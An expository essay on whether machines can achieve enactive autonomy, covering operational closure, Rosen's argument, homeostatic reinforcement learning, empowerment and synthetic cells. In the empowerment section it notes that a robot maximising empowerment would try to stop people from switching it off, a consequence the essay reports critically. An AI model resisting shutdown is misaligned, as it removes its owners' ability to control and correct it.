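A machine could lower its leak by learning to control what reaches its sensors. In *Learning by Stimulation Avoidance* (2016), Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami studied simulated neural networks whose connections change to favour behaviour that stops outside stimulation. They connected a network of 100 neurons to a robot with two distance sensors. The sensors stimulated the network when the robot was near a wall, and activity in two groups of neurons turned the robot left or right.

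The robot learned to avoid walls when turning away from a wall stopped the stimulation. Robots that received constant stimulation, whatever they did, were stimulated more overall but didn't learn. They avoided walls to some extent, but only because the extra activity made them steer at random. The amount of stimulation therefore could not explain the learning, which required feedback from the robot's own movements. *Learning by Stimulation Avoidance* presents this result as contradicting an earlier hypothesis that the intensity of stimulation drives changes in a network. *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020) connects stimulus avoidance in biological and artificial networks with how a network organizes its own boundary.

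Learning to avoid walls should reduce the leak, since fewer unexpected signals would reach the network, but other changes would reduce it too. A network that stopped responding to its sensors would have no leak, and neither would one in a robot moved to a huge empty hall. Non-trivial closure would help identify the network that ignores its sensors, because that network would score zero, like the sealed coin. To rule out the empty hall, an investigator would have to measure the leak in the same arena before and after learning.

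### Software projects over time

The largest empirical study applies a related idea to groups of people and the software they write. *Causal symmetrization as an empirical signature of operational autonomy in complex systems* (Gosme, 2025) analysed 50 open-source projects, including Linux, Kubernetes and PostgreSQL, over 11,042 project-months. It calculated a monthly persistence score for each project by multiplying the share of changed files that survived by the share of their original lines that survived, then compared this score with the developers' activity.

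Gosme used Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one series improves forecasts of a second beyond what the second's own past provides. The leak tests essentially the same thing. In young projects, activity predicted structure better than structure predicted activity, and the ratio between the two directions was 0.71 (the paper also gives 0.65). In mature projects the ratio was 0.94, so the two directions were nearly equal. Gosme attributes the change to the established codebase, which restricts what developers can do because new code must fit existing interfaces and pass automatic tests.

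Multiplying activity by persistence also better predicted whether a project would survive the next 12 months. The combined score ranked a surviving project above a failing one 88% of the time, compared with 81% for activity alone and 47% for the project's age, which is no better than chance.

The result about symmetry is shakier. It held when Gosme placed the boundary between the early and mature phases at 20%, 33% or 50%, but it weakened or reversed at 25% and 40%. He takes this as a sign that projects mature in bursts. It seems at least as likely that the result is unstable, since 25% lies between two values at which the effect appears. The paper also has basic statistical errors, such as variances in one table that are not the squares of the standard deviations beside them.

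Gosme says that operational closure requires symmetry but doesn't prove it, and he accepts that a shared outside influence could produce the same pattern. The requirement itself is doubtful. If two processes sustain each other at a constant rate, neither helps to forecast the other, because neither varies. Two processes can also depend on each other without predicting each other equally well. Later in the paper, Gosme drops his caution and writes that such projects satisfy Rosen's formal criteria for closure, which the data can't show. The system also includes thousands of developers, so the result is weak evidence about whether software could be autonomous without them.

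### A clock and a bacterium

A correctly set 24-hour clock that keeps perfect time is informationally closed, since the hour it shows now determines the hour it will show next. If the environment is the position of the sun, divided into 24 steps, the clock's non-trivial closure is log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, the maximum for a system with 24 equally likely states. Yet the clock makes none of its own parts, and it matches the sun only because its owner set it.

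*E. coli* scores worse on informational closure. When lactose arrives unpredictably, the cell starts making different enzymes, so the environment adds information about the cell's next state and the leak is above zero. This is an ordinary perturbation and is compatible with operational closure. Informational closure and operational closure are therefore different properties despite their similar names, and a machine with zero leak may be less like an organism than one that responds to its surroundings.

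The time scale also matters, as it did for the delivery robot. A ten-year recording that included the clock's owner among the variables would show a leak, because the owner would have to replace the batteries.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, distinguish correlations that matter to the system itself from those that are merely statistical. The clock's agreement with the sun, for example, matters to its owner but makes no difference to the clock. The four one-step measures count both kinds of correlation without distinguishing them.

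*Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) is a conceptual paper that reports no experiments or measurements. It argues that an agent compresses its many small-scale states into a few large-scale variables, which in turn constrain the small-scale states. Such a system has an internal gap between the state it anticipates and the one it reaches, which it uses to correct itself. It also has an external gap between its own dynamics and an observer's model of them.

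A steam-engine governor fails Horibe and Suzuki's test for agency because it regulates speed through a direct mechanical link, without compressing any information. Large language models compress information and use the result to guide their output, but Horibe and Suzuki deny them agency because designers set the objective that shaped them. A bacterium qualifies as a minimal agent because its constraints come from its self-maintenance.

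*E. coli* respond to a rise in temperature by preparing for a loss of oxygen. When experimenters reversed the usual relation between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. This has been cited as evidence that a bacterium's dynamics can change in ways a fixed model doesn't capture. But the change happened in a lineage over many generations, so it doesn't show that any single bacterium's dynamics can change in this way.

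The external gap is also hard to quantify. Horibe and Suzuki say that it concerns how the system is organized and would remain even if the observer's model predicted the system perfectly. A statistical measure would then have nothing to detect. They accept that information measures still evaluate a system from the outside. Their verdict on language models depends on who set the training objective, which an investigator has to learn from the machine's history.

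## Whether a computer can be closed or can only simulate closure

Enactive researchers have usually assumed that computers can't be autonomous, because a computer takes in symbols, changes them according to its program and outputs others. The philosophers Mario Villalobos and Joe Dewhurst disagreed in 2018, arguing that a physically built Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, can be operationally closed and determined by its own structure, and that an engineer could in principle make it precarious too.

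In a summary on the cognitive science blog iCog, Dewhurst calls the enactivists' idea of computation old-fashioned. On newer "mechanistic" accounts, a computer is a mechanism that systematically changes physical states, whether or not those states represent anything.

### A Turing machine and its tape

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. What the head does next depends on the symbol, the machine's internal state and a table of rules. Four rules are enough for an example:

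| Internal state | Head reads | Head writes | Head moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | Right | B |
| A | 1 | 0 | Right | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | Left | A |
| B | 1 | 0 | Left | A |

Suppose the head starts in state A on the left of two cells that both hold 0. It writes a 1, moves right, writes another 1 and moves back. It reads the 1 it wrote two steps earlier, changes it to 0, moves right, does the same there and moves back. After these four steps everything is as it was at the start, and the cycle repeats for as long as the machine has power.

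Villalobos and Dewhurst compare the loop between a Turing machine's head and its tape to a thermostat. If the sensor is in one house and the radiator in another, the sensor affects the radiator but the radiator never affects the sensor, so the system has a clear entry and exit. If both are in the same house, the air carries the radiator's effect back to the sensor, and the circuit has no natural beginning. A Turing machine that read from one tape and wrote on another would be like the thermostat split between two houses. With a single tape, what the head reads depends on what it has written, and what it writes depends on what it reads. Maturana called this kind of circuit functionally closed, and Villalobos and Dewhurst argue that enactivists mean the same thing by operational closure.

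In this argument, the tape is the machine's environment. Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, so the head and its rules correspond to the person and the tape corresponds to the paper. The machine changes the tape, and those changes affect what the machine does next.

Villalobos and Dewhurst next consider self-determination, which they equate with structural determinism. A 0 on the tape triggers their example machine to write a 1, but a machine with different rules might leave the 0 unchanged. Similarly, they say, a program stored on the tape works as instructions only for a machine with a suitable structure.

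Finally, they imagine a mobile Turing machine that runs on chemical fuel and uses its computations to find more, so that its computing and its fuel supply depend on each other. In the version on iCog, the machine also maintains its own physical structure.

The argument works well as a challenge to enactivists to apply their criterion for closure consistently. Evan Thompson describes the nervous system as closed because what an animal senses depends on how it moves, and how it moves depends on what it senses. If that loop is enough to make a nervous system closed, enactivists need a reason why a similar loop through a tape isn't enough to make a machine closed.

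### What the loop leaves out

One reason is that the machine's operations don't enable one another. If the example machine's writing mechanism jams, the head still moves back and forth and reads a 0 each time. If its motor jams, the head still reads and rewrites the same cell. Writing and moving influence what the head reads, but reading would continue without them. The machine therefore fails Di Paolo and Thompson's test for the same reason as the thermostat.

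Villalobos and Dewhurst also change what they count as the system partway through the argument. They include the tape when they argue that the circuit is closed, but treat it as an environment that perturbs the machine when they argue that the machine determines its own responses. They can reply coherently that the tape is physically outside the machine but functionally inside it. But then the closed system is the head and tape together, while only the head responds to perturbations.

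Self-determination doesn't help much either, since Maturana thought it was true of every physical system. The fuel-seeking machine closely resembles the delivery robot, whose activities stop when its charge runs out, though its wiring and software survive. Villalobos and Dewhurst claim only, in this part of their case, that a precarious computer is conceivable.

*Conscious Enactive Computation* (Estrada, 2018) also argues that the argument fails as it stands. Estrada accepts that the machine and its tape form a functional loop, but points out that a thermostat and a house do too, and they don't build themselves. The Turing machine's loop closes at a single scale, the operations of the head on the tape, whereas organisms maintain themselves across many scales. He takes Mossio's account of closure to require at least two scales.

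Estrada tries to describe closure at another scale, using the machine's table of rules. The rules define a set of states and the moves between them, which can be drawn as circles joined by arrows. If the arrows lead back to an earlier state, the machine follows a closed path through its state space. Water also follows a closed path when it freezes and thaws, as does an organism when it regains equilibrium after a disturbance. Estrada argues that such paths are a more fundamental form of closure than organizational closure, and that they put computers and organisms on an equal footing.

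Equating closure with a return to an earlier state makes closure too easy to achieve. Any deterministic machine with a finite number of configurations, such as a traffic light, must eventually repeat one if it runs long enough without outside interference, and it then cycles forever. Water that freezes and thaws also returns to an earlier state, but it does not cause its own return. An *E. coli* cell may never be in exactly the same molecular state twice, yet it keeps its organization. Estrada himself says that a system can follow a closed path without organizational closure, which is a good reason not to substitute one for the other.

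The table of rules doesn't provide the missing scale in Montévil and Mossio's sense either. The mechanism that embodies the rules is a constraint, because it steers the head and stays unchanged. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the head in turn, because nothing the head does repairs or replaces it.

### A membrane in a program

A program could come closer by representing the production of parts. Varela, Maturana and their colleague Ricardo Uribe published the first computer model of autopoiesis in 1974. It consists of particles on a grid that follow a few rules:

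- Next to a catalyst, two particles of substrate turn into one link.
- Neighbouring links can bond into a chain, and the chain can close into a ring around the catalyst.
- Links decay at random into substrate, including links in the ring.

Substrate can pass through the ring, but links and the catalyst can't, so loose links collect inside. When a link in the ring decays, a loose link can drift into the gap and bond there, repairing the ring that keeps the other loose links inside.

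In the 1990s the computer scientist Barry McMullin found that the published description didn't produce this behaviour reliably. Loose links inside the ring bonded to one another and got stuck, so they couldn't reach the gaps. The original code contained a rule, left out of the article, that kept loose links from bonding when they were near the ring. McMullin and Varela reported this in 1997, along with a new version of the model in which the membrane did repair itself.

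The extra rule may be legitimate, since the molecules of real membranes also have particular properties that make repair possible. But the need for it shows that production, bonding and decay alone aren't enough. A reader of the 1974 article would have believed that self-repair followed from the published rules, when it depended on the extra rule, which specifically helped the membrane.

Another difficulty is that the model's essential catalysts, as Rubin and colleagues point out, came from outside the system. No rule produces them. The 1974 article's checklist for autopoiesis allowed permanent components of this kind if they were needed to make the others, but Rosen's condition doesn't.

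The membrane's processes actually depend on one another. If someone deletes the catalyst from the computer's memory, no new links appear and the ring eventually falls apart. Like the glider, the membrane therefore seems to be a real instance of closure among processes.

A program that simulates a cell membrane as a ring of links only represents the chemistry. The computer contains no lipid, and a link "decays" because a rule changes a stored value that the memory would otherwise have kept. The processor and memory work the same way whether the ring is whole or broken. A more elaborate program could include simulated enzymes that wear out and replace one another, but the circuits would still control the computer, and the simulated enzymes wouldn't maintain them.

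A program's dependence on a processor it doesn't maintain differs from a cell's dependence on the laws of physics, because only the processor can wear out.

### Rosen's case against computable models

Rosen made a stronger claim. He held that a program can't fully model a system that is closed to efficient causation, let alone realize one. His reasoning starts from the regress of makers, which Rubin and colleagues set out with letters: F makes B out of A, F₁ makes F out of B, F₂ makes F₁ out of F, and so on. The regress stops if B can do F₂'s job:

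F(A) = B

F₁(B) = F

B(F) = F₁

Every maker now has a maker inside the system. F makes B, which is the raw material of F₁ and also its maker. According to Rubin and colleagues, Rosen thought mechanisms couldn't have this organization because they follow fixed rules, whereas the parts of an organism can exchange causal roles.

Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart answered him in 2009 with a model in the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that has the same computing power as a Turing machine. A function in this notation can take other functions as inputs and return functions, so the same expression can act as maker, material and product. They concluded, in a passage that Estrada quotes, that there are "no conceptual or principled problems" in simulating closure.

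Three toy programs show that circularity alone is not an obstacle. Suppose program F returns B whatever its input, B returns F₁, and F₁ returns F. All three conditions hold, and each program finishes in one step.

A defender of Rosen could object that F₁ in the toy programs returns F even if its input is nonsense, so B plays no real part in making F. Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie made a similar objection in 2007. In reply to a refutation by Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho, he argued that critics had replaced Rosen's definitions with looser ones. Rubin and colleagues similarly object that the 2009 model's equations don't accurately represent Rosen's scheme.

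They may be right, in which case the model doesn't refute Rosen. But one failed translation doesn't show that every translation must fail. To show that, Rosen's side has to identify something in the scheme that no program can reproduce. The exchange of causal roles doesn't seem to qualify, since the lambda calculus makes no fixed distinction between a function and its input.

Rubin and colleagues give protein folding as an example. A cell needs folded enzymes to maintain its organization, and they say that enzymes can't fold their active sites outside that organization. They add that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, relies on experimentally determined structures, and its predictions still don't match them perfectly.

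Neither point shows that protein folding is uncomputable. A program that learns from experimental data is still a program, and imperfect predictions may only mean that it needs better data or a better method. The claim about cells is also too broad. Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues unfolded the enzyme ribonuclease in a test tube and found that it could refold and become active again without a cell. Many other proteins need help from the cell to fold, but that doesn't make their folding uncomputable.

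### The halting argument

Rubin and colleagues also offer a more general argument. The 2009 model uses a notion of computability under which a computation needn't finish. They argue that if every computation has to halt after a finite number of steps, the model runs into the halting problem and becomes uncomputable, which proves Rosen right.

The toy programs show that the endlessness comes from trying to write F out in full. Replacing each name with the program it stands for gives a program that returns a program that returns a program, without end. But a computer can run F without writing it out this way.

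The halting problem is to find a single method for determining, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing showed in 1936 that no such method exists. Suppose a program H could do it. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is yes and stops if it is no. If D receives its own text, it halts exactly when it doesn't halt, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

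The proof rules out a method that works for all programs, but it doesn't make the behaviour of any particular program uncomputable. The two-cell Turing machine, for example, clearly never halts. Dividing *n* by 4 and looking up the remainder gives its configuration after *n* steps. This calculation always halts, so the machine's endless behaviour is computable even if every computation is required to finish.

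Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, note that Turing counted π as a computable number because a procedure can produce as many of its digits as someone asks for. Similarly, a cell's cycle of production would be computable if a program could calculate the cell's state at any requested time. A simulation of a bacterium could even end when the bacterium dies.

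Rubin and colleagues say that to prove a system has achieved closure in a finite time, a supervisor must check that all its causal loops resolve without hanging. In their account, this "maps directly" to checking whether a program halts, but they don't give the method needed to prove that, one for turning any program into a network that closes if and only if the program halts.

Even with such a recipe, the result would only be that no single test for closure works on every possible network. Estrada notes that deciding in general whether a path will close is equivalent to the halting problem, yet he also says that Turing machines very commonly follow closed paths. Similarly, the Game of Life can run any program, so no method can predict the fate of every pattern, but working out the next step takes only a count of neighbours, and a glider on an empty, endless grid will obviously keep going.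 A living cell can also be closed without anyone having proved that it is.

So the conclusion doesn't follow. The proposed definition would also make the program that runs a traffic light uncomputable, because that program is designed not to halt. Rubin and colleagues do call their conclusions provisional, and they accept that the 2009 model uses the standard notion of computability in computer science.

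Earlier, the same paper uses "non-computable" to mean that no procedure for manipulating symbols can fully capture how a living thing produces the conditions of its own existence. Such a system may still be possible to simulate. The paper also distinguishes Rosen's claim that no algorithm can generate a system's behaviour from Maturana and Varela's weaker claim about explanation. A program could predict everything a bacterium does without explaining why the bacterium is autonomous. That seems plausible, but the halting problem has no bearing on it.

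### Computing closure and having it

The debate often runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- **Closure is uncomputable.** No program can reproduce the behaviour of a closed system, as Rosen held.
- **Closure is computable, but a simulation doesn't have it.** A program can reproduce a closed system's behaviour without maintaining anything that keeps the program running.
- **A computer could have closure if its hardware were part of the loop.** Its computing would have to help make and repair the parts that do the computing.

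Someone can reject Rosen's claim and accept the other two. By comparison, a forecasting program can calculate tomorrow's rain without getting the computer wet, but real rain can still fall on a computer.

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands similarly distinguish being modelable from being a computer. In their example, a program can calculate how a Watt governor will regulate a steam engine, but the governor itself calculates nothing. Likewise, a sequential computer can work out an enzyme's behaviour without binding any molecules. They treat closed, self-preserving dynamics as mathematically describable in computational terms, so their view of closure is closer to that of Mossio, Longo and Stewart than to Rosen's.

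Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands conjecture, however, that agency and mind may involve something non-algorithmic, though they acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated undecidability in the physical world. If each state of a system follows mechanically from the one before, they argue, there is no gap in which the system could decide anything. This seems to be an argument about determinism more than computability, because a deterministic process that no program could calculate would leave no gap either. A random event would leave one, but a coin toss doesn't amount to a decision, and an engineer can easily connect a computer to a random source such as radioactive decay.

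Their best evidence is an experiment by Garvie and colleagues, who evolved robot controllers directly on a chip with configurable transistors. The circuits exploited electrical side effects specific to where on the chip they had evolved. When the researchers moved a circuit to another chip, or even to another part of the same one, it performed much worse. Algorithms derived from a detailed analysis of the circuits failed to reproduce their behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can easily omit something that matters, as the 1974 article did, but not that no model could include it.

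The experiment also bears on the biologist Johannes Jaeger's argument, in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024), that today's AI can imitate agency but is extremely unlikely to achieve it. Jaeger bases this on several differences between organisms and algorithms. Organisms manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, while an algorithm gets its goals and its computing environment from someone else. The symbolic and the physical are inseparable in an organism, but computers are designed to isolate software from hardware. Organisms also face a world full of ill-defined problems, while algorithms work on problems that somebody has already defined.

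Jaeger's comparison mainly supports the claim that a running program lacks closure, and it doesn't depend on Rosen being right about computability. Its reason is practical: software that can move freely between machines has no particular body to maintain. But isolating software from hardware is a design choice. The evolved circuits couldn't be separated from their chip, yet they did nothing to produce or repair it. Removing the isolation is therefore not enough, because the computing also has to help maintain the hardware.

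*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects computational closure for a different reason. It argues that no purely computational process can realize organizational closure, because computation depends on an observer who decides which physical states count as which symbols. Mechanistic accounts deny this premise, but even if it is true, the conclusion covers only computation considered apart from any machine. Whether a circuit would fail without repair doesn't depend on which voltages an observer counts as a 1. If a machine did repair and replace its own circuits, describing it as computing wouldn't undo its closure.

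*Computation as Organisation* (2026) avoids this separation by defining computation as something that an organized physical system does. An algorithmic step is a change that the system's constraints reliably produce, and computation ends when the system's organization collapses, whether or not a program has halted. Under this definition a living cell computes, so computing and closure are compatible. But the definition is so broad that any organized system with repeatable changes of state has an algorithm, and it doesn't distinguish systems that maintain their own organization from those that depend on outside repair.

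The compatibility doesn't depend on such a broad definition. In 2000, bioengineers built a genetic switch in *E. coli* from two genes, each of which makes a protein that blocks the other. The switch stays in one of two states until a chemical or thermal signal flips it, so it stores one bit, and the cell makes the proteins that store it. If an engineer used the switch to control an enzyme that the cell needed, the stored bit would also help keep the cell alive. An ordinary computer, by contrast, doesn't make its own memory, and that memory would last just as well if the computer's programs never ran.

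## Building artificial agents to meet the conditions

The arguments that a computer could never be operationally closed are weak, but an engineer still needs to know how to build an agent that is. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) proposed two design principles for this. They wrote mainly for researchers in embodied AI, who give artificial agents a body and sensors and let behaviour arise from how these interact with the world.

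### Why a body and sensors are not enough

A robot that keeps sensing its surroundings doesn't need a detailed internal map, which would soon go out of date. Its movements change what it senses, and what it senses changes its next movement. Froese and Ziemke think a loop like this is necessary but not sufficient for anything to matter to an agent.

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the example of a torpedo that homes in on a ship. It has sensors, a rudder and feedback between them, but it exists just as well when it is switched off. An organism has to keep going, Jonas wrote, because "to be going is its very existence". Finding food therefore matters to the organism in a way that hitting the ship doesn't matter to the torpedo.

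Writing motives into the program doesn't seem to help an agent meet the conditions. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot that the psychologist Domenico Parisi gave two extra inputs, one for hunger and one for thirst. The inputs affected what the robot did, but the robot would have done the same if he had labelled the second one "boredom".

This is a better explanation of what fails than of what would work. Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that a meaningful perspective doesn't follow logically from a precarious existence, and they ask readers to judge the link between the two by the coherence of the whole theory.

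### What the two principles ask of an engineer

Under the first principle, an agent must be able to generate "its own systemic identity at some level of description". In embodied AI, engineers build a robot and let its behaviour emerge. Froese and Ziemke want them to build surroundings in which an agent forms by itself, and to let the behaviour emerge from that agent, which they call second-order emergence. The principle also requires that the agent could turn into something else or fall apart, so a program that stays the same program whatever happens to it would not meet it.

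The second principle, adaptivity, requires an agent to regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a limit on its survival. In the weak form, the engineer sets the limit and studies how the agent stays within it. In the strong form, the limit comes from the agent's own organization, which is possible only if the agent already satisfies the first principle.

Froese and Ziemke also expect a practical benefit. A robot that only regulates its temperature can't do anything about a burnt-out temperature sensor, whereas a system that maintained its whole organization would also maintain the sensor. This is plausible, since organisms repair their own regulating machinery, but in 2009 no artificial system met both principles, so nobody could test it.

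### Habits that keep themselves going

Barandiaran's sensorimotor closure is the easiest condition to start with, because it concerns only the robot's habits. *Autonomy and Enactivism* develops the idea with two simulated robots.

The first, which Miguel Aguilera, Barandiaran and colleagues described in 2013, had a "brain" of two coupled oscillators and moved towards the source of a signal. The researchers then gave a copy of the brain a recording of the same sensory input, but didn't let it control any movement. The copy didn't produce the same pattern of oscillation, so the pattern depended on the robot's movement as well as on what it sensed. A self-sustaining habit needs this kind of dependence.

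The second robot, by Matthew Egbert and Barandiaran in 2014, formed its own habits. As it moved, its controller created markers, each recording a combination of sensor readings and motor settings and how that combination was changing. When the robot came near the same combination again, the marker pushed the motors to change in the same way. Each such visit strengthened the marker, and markers that the robot didn't revisit faded. Under some conditions the robot settled into repeating patterns of movement that differed with its surroundings.

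These patterns last only if the robot keeps performing them, but that is because the programmers made the markers fade. The robot's body doesn't depend on its habits, and a habit of driving in circles until the battery died would strengthen its markers just as much as a habit of recharging would. If repetition is the only norm, a habit can be bad for the robot only by crowding out another. Later in 2014, Egbert and the roboticist Lola Cañamero partly fixed this by linking the strengthening of habits to variables the robot had to regulate.

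### Keeping internal variables in bounds

Other researchers start from those variables. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it a numerical reward for what it does, and in the homeostatic version the reward depends on the agent's internal state. In a common form, the agent's drive D is its distance from a target state, and the reward is the reduction in drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

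Suppose an agent is 4 units of energy below its target and eats a meal worth 3. Its drive falls from 4 to 1, so the reward is 3. If the agent is only 1 unit short, the same meal takes it 2 units over the target, its drive rises from 1 to 2, and the reward is −1. The same rule therefore makes food good for a hungry agent and bad for a full one.

Early versions of homeostatic reinforcement learning changed the agent's internal state in separate steps. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Gutkin, 2021) made it change continuously, so the agent has to keep acting to stay near its target. Also in 2021, Naoto Yoshida and colleagues built an agent that *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes as a neural homeostat. The agent received information about the outside world, its own movements and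 its internal state, and its reward combined homeostasis with a penalty for moving.

In 2024 Yoshida and colleagues trained larger neural networks in this way and compared several definitions of the reward. Defining it as the reduction in drive worked best, and the trained agents behaved differently depending on what their simulated bodies needed. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions an extension in which each need has its own sub-agent, and the sub-agents compete to choose the next action. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes that agents also track heat, strain on their motors and their own uncertainty, each with a preferred range. A weight λ sets how much staying in range matters relative to the agent's task.

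Homeostatic agents do well on adaptivity, at least in its weak form, because they act before a variable reaches its limit. Most, however, fail the test for closure. In one experiment by Yoshida's group, for example, the program ended the run if the internal state strayed too far from its target, a limit that Beer and colleagues call extrinsic.

If the variable is the charge in a real battery, the agent can have a closed loop of activities, like the delivery robot, but still not make or repair its parts. Froese and Ziemke consider a more organic case, EcoBot-II, which got its electricity from microbes that digested biomass. They ask readers to imagine that it could also find all its own biomass. Foraging would then keep the microbes alive, and the microbes would power the foraging. They suggest that the autonomous system would be this loop, which includes part of the environment, and they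 agree with the robot's builders that the machine was only one partner in a symbiosis. Their reading makes it easier to satisfy the first principle, but somebody else still has to replace the motors.

### Keeping options open

Choosing variables and targets one at a time leaves a lot to the engineer. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, propose a single quantity that they think could replace the whole list. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions could carry to its own later sensor readings:

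E(s) = max I(S′; A)

Here *s* is the current situation, *A* is the agent's action, *S′* is its next sensor reading, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on the actions.

A hypothetical robot on a tiled floor can stay put or move one tile in any of four directions, and it senses which tile it is on. In the open, its five actions lead to five different readings, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner, two of the moves bump into walls, which leaves three readings and about 1.6 bits. With a flat battery, every action has the same result, and empowerment is zero. A robot that tries to keep its empowerment high will avoid corners and flat batteries even though nobody told it to.

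Guckelsberger and Salge report a 2014 simulation in which agents of this kind kept themselves alive despite severe energy shortages. The programmers didn't need to define death as a bad outcome, because a dead agent already had an empowerment of zero. The same reasoning implies that a robot would try to stop people from switching it off. Guckelsberger and Salge mention this consequence but don't treat it as a drawback, though the robot's owners probably would.

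Empowerment also gives an unusual account of adaptivity. Suppose an agent is crossing a narrow bridge in a high wind, and a fall would destroy it instantly. No gradual damage would warn it, but its prospects are still worse near the edge than in the middle, and empowerment can reflect that difference.

The larger claim is that an agent that keeps its empowerment above zero "realises" closure. Supposedly, the agent must keep its organization intact to keep its empowerment, and the intact organization allows it to keep its empowerment. The conclusion doesn't follow. A program could steer a dot around a maze and keep the dot's empowerment above zero by avoiding one square that the dot could never leave. If the dot entered that square, its empowerment would be zero, but the dot would stay intact. A frozen *E. coli* cell can't act either, and its organization survives. Guckelsberger and Salge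 accept that empowerment can be zero while the organization is intact, and they treat zero empowerment as a different definition of death.

They also concede that maximizing empowerment doesn't make an agent precarious, and that they haven't shown that such an agent produces or maintains its own boundary. So empowerment is a promising way for an already closed system to preserve itself, but it doesn't make a system closed.

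### Minimizing free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle starts from the idea that a thing that lasts must keep returning to a limited range of states. A fish that lasts is usually in water. In the mathematics, an observation *o* is surprising if the system's model gives it a low probability p(*o*). The system can't easily calculate this surprise, but it can reduce a quantity that is never smaller, the free energy F:

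F = −ln p(*o*) + the mismatch between its beliefs and the best beliefs given *o*

An agent can reduce the mismatch between what it expects and what it observes by revising its beliefs or by acting. Someone who expects a body temperature of 37°C and measures 35°C can conclude that the thermometer is wrong or put on a coat. Engineers who build "active inference" agents use the second option. They design the agent's model to expect the observations they want, and the agent acts to produce those observations.

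The principle also assumes a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates inside from outside. Once an observer knows the state of the blanket, the outside gives no further information about the inside. In a 2013 simulation of particles in a "primordial soup", Friston found a cluster with a blanket around it, and the states inside the cluster predicted movements outside it.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer argued in *Laying down a forking path* (2022) that supporters of the free energy principle had confused Markov blankets with the boundaries that closed systems produce. They seem to be right. When people whisper a message along a row, the person in the middle is a Markov blanket between the two ends, but the people at the ends do not keep her alive. A Markov blanket is defined by which variables predict which others, so it has the same weakness as the information measures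 of closure.

Their other main objection is that the principle describes systems whose long-run statistics stay constant, whereas in the enactive approach an organism's past can change which variables matter and what laws govern them. A child who learns to read, for instance, gains ways of interacting with the world that no earlier list of her states included.

Julian Kiverstein, Michael Kirchhoff and Tom Froese, in *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), thought it was too soon to call the two approaches incompatible. They hoped that active inference could provide a formal model of sensorimotor autonomy, which enactive researchers have mostly described in words. The objection from history leaves some room for this, since a description with fixed variables can be good enough for a limited period, as the delivery robot's week-long map was. But a formal model of autonomy doesn't by itself make an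 agent autonomous. An engineer who follows this route can build an agent that corrects deviations from what it expects, but the engineer still has to supply both the expectations and a body that depends on them.

### Growing a cell

Froese and Ziemke found that the best attempts to meet their first principle came from simulated chemistry. Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki added three rules to the 1974 computer model of a self-repairing membrane. Loose links could insert themselves into the membrane, links at a sharp corner could drop out, and membrane links could shift into empty neighbouring spaces. The simulated cell began to drift. When there was more substrate on one side, the cell moved toward it, because its membrane broke and mended more often on the opposite side. Rounder cells moved faster than spiky ones.

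The rules include nothing about moving towards food, and Froese and Ziemke call the result a minimal model of a system with goals of its own. That seems generous, because the movement is a by-product of repair, and the cell would move in the same way whether it had plenty of substrate or was about to run out. A bacterium has separate steering machinery that it can adjust. Froese and Ziemke accept that the cell lacks adaptivity, and suggest letting it control how often links drop out, which would change its shape and so its speed. The simulated cell also does nothing to maintain the computer it runs on.

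Real chemistry avoids that last problem. In 2001 Pier Luigi Luisi's group in Zurich made small bubbles with membranes of fatty acid. The membranes helped a reaction that produced more fatty acid, while a second reaction destroyed the fatty acid. Depending on the balance between the two, the bubbles grew, held steady or disappeared. The membrane and the reaction that produces it form a closed loop, which is precarious without a rule written to make it so. But the bubbles couldn't change either reaction to keep from disappearing. The experimenters controlled the balance by choosing the ingredients.

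A system built in Lausanne in 2020 came closer to renewing its own constraints. Barbora Lavickova, Nadanai Laohakunakorn and Sebastian Maerkl used a mixture of molecules that makes proteins from DNA, and had it make some of the proteins it needed to keep working, which it did for more than a day. But the mixture couldn't make its own ribosomes, and it sat in a chamber on a chip that the researchers had built and kept supplied.

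Luisa Damiano and Pasquale Stano have argued that AI researchers should use synthetic cells of this kind as material. The evidence so far supports their view that chemistry is the most direct route to closure, but an agent that can barely maintain itself is far from being able to do practical tasks such as delivering a parcel.

### Rafiee and Sutton's call for enactive AI

Interest in the subject has spread to mainstream machine learning, including to Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) call for bringing enactive ideas into the field and pick out four: experience, the inseparability of action and perception, autonomy and embodiment.

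Rafiee and Sutton call an agent autonomous if it produces and maintains itself, and if doing so gives it standards of success. They ask whether each kind of AI can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standards come from the agent. They answer no to both for supervised learning, which copies labels that people provide. A control system such as a thermostat can measure how far it is from its target at any moment. A reinforcement learner does better because it can evaluate a whole course of action by its results, but somebody else still wrote the reward function. Rafiee and Sutton regard active inference and intrinsic rewards, such as a reward for learning to predict something, as steps towards more independence. They write that full autonomy "remains unrealized".

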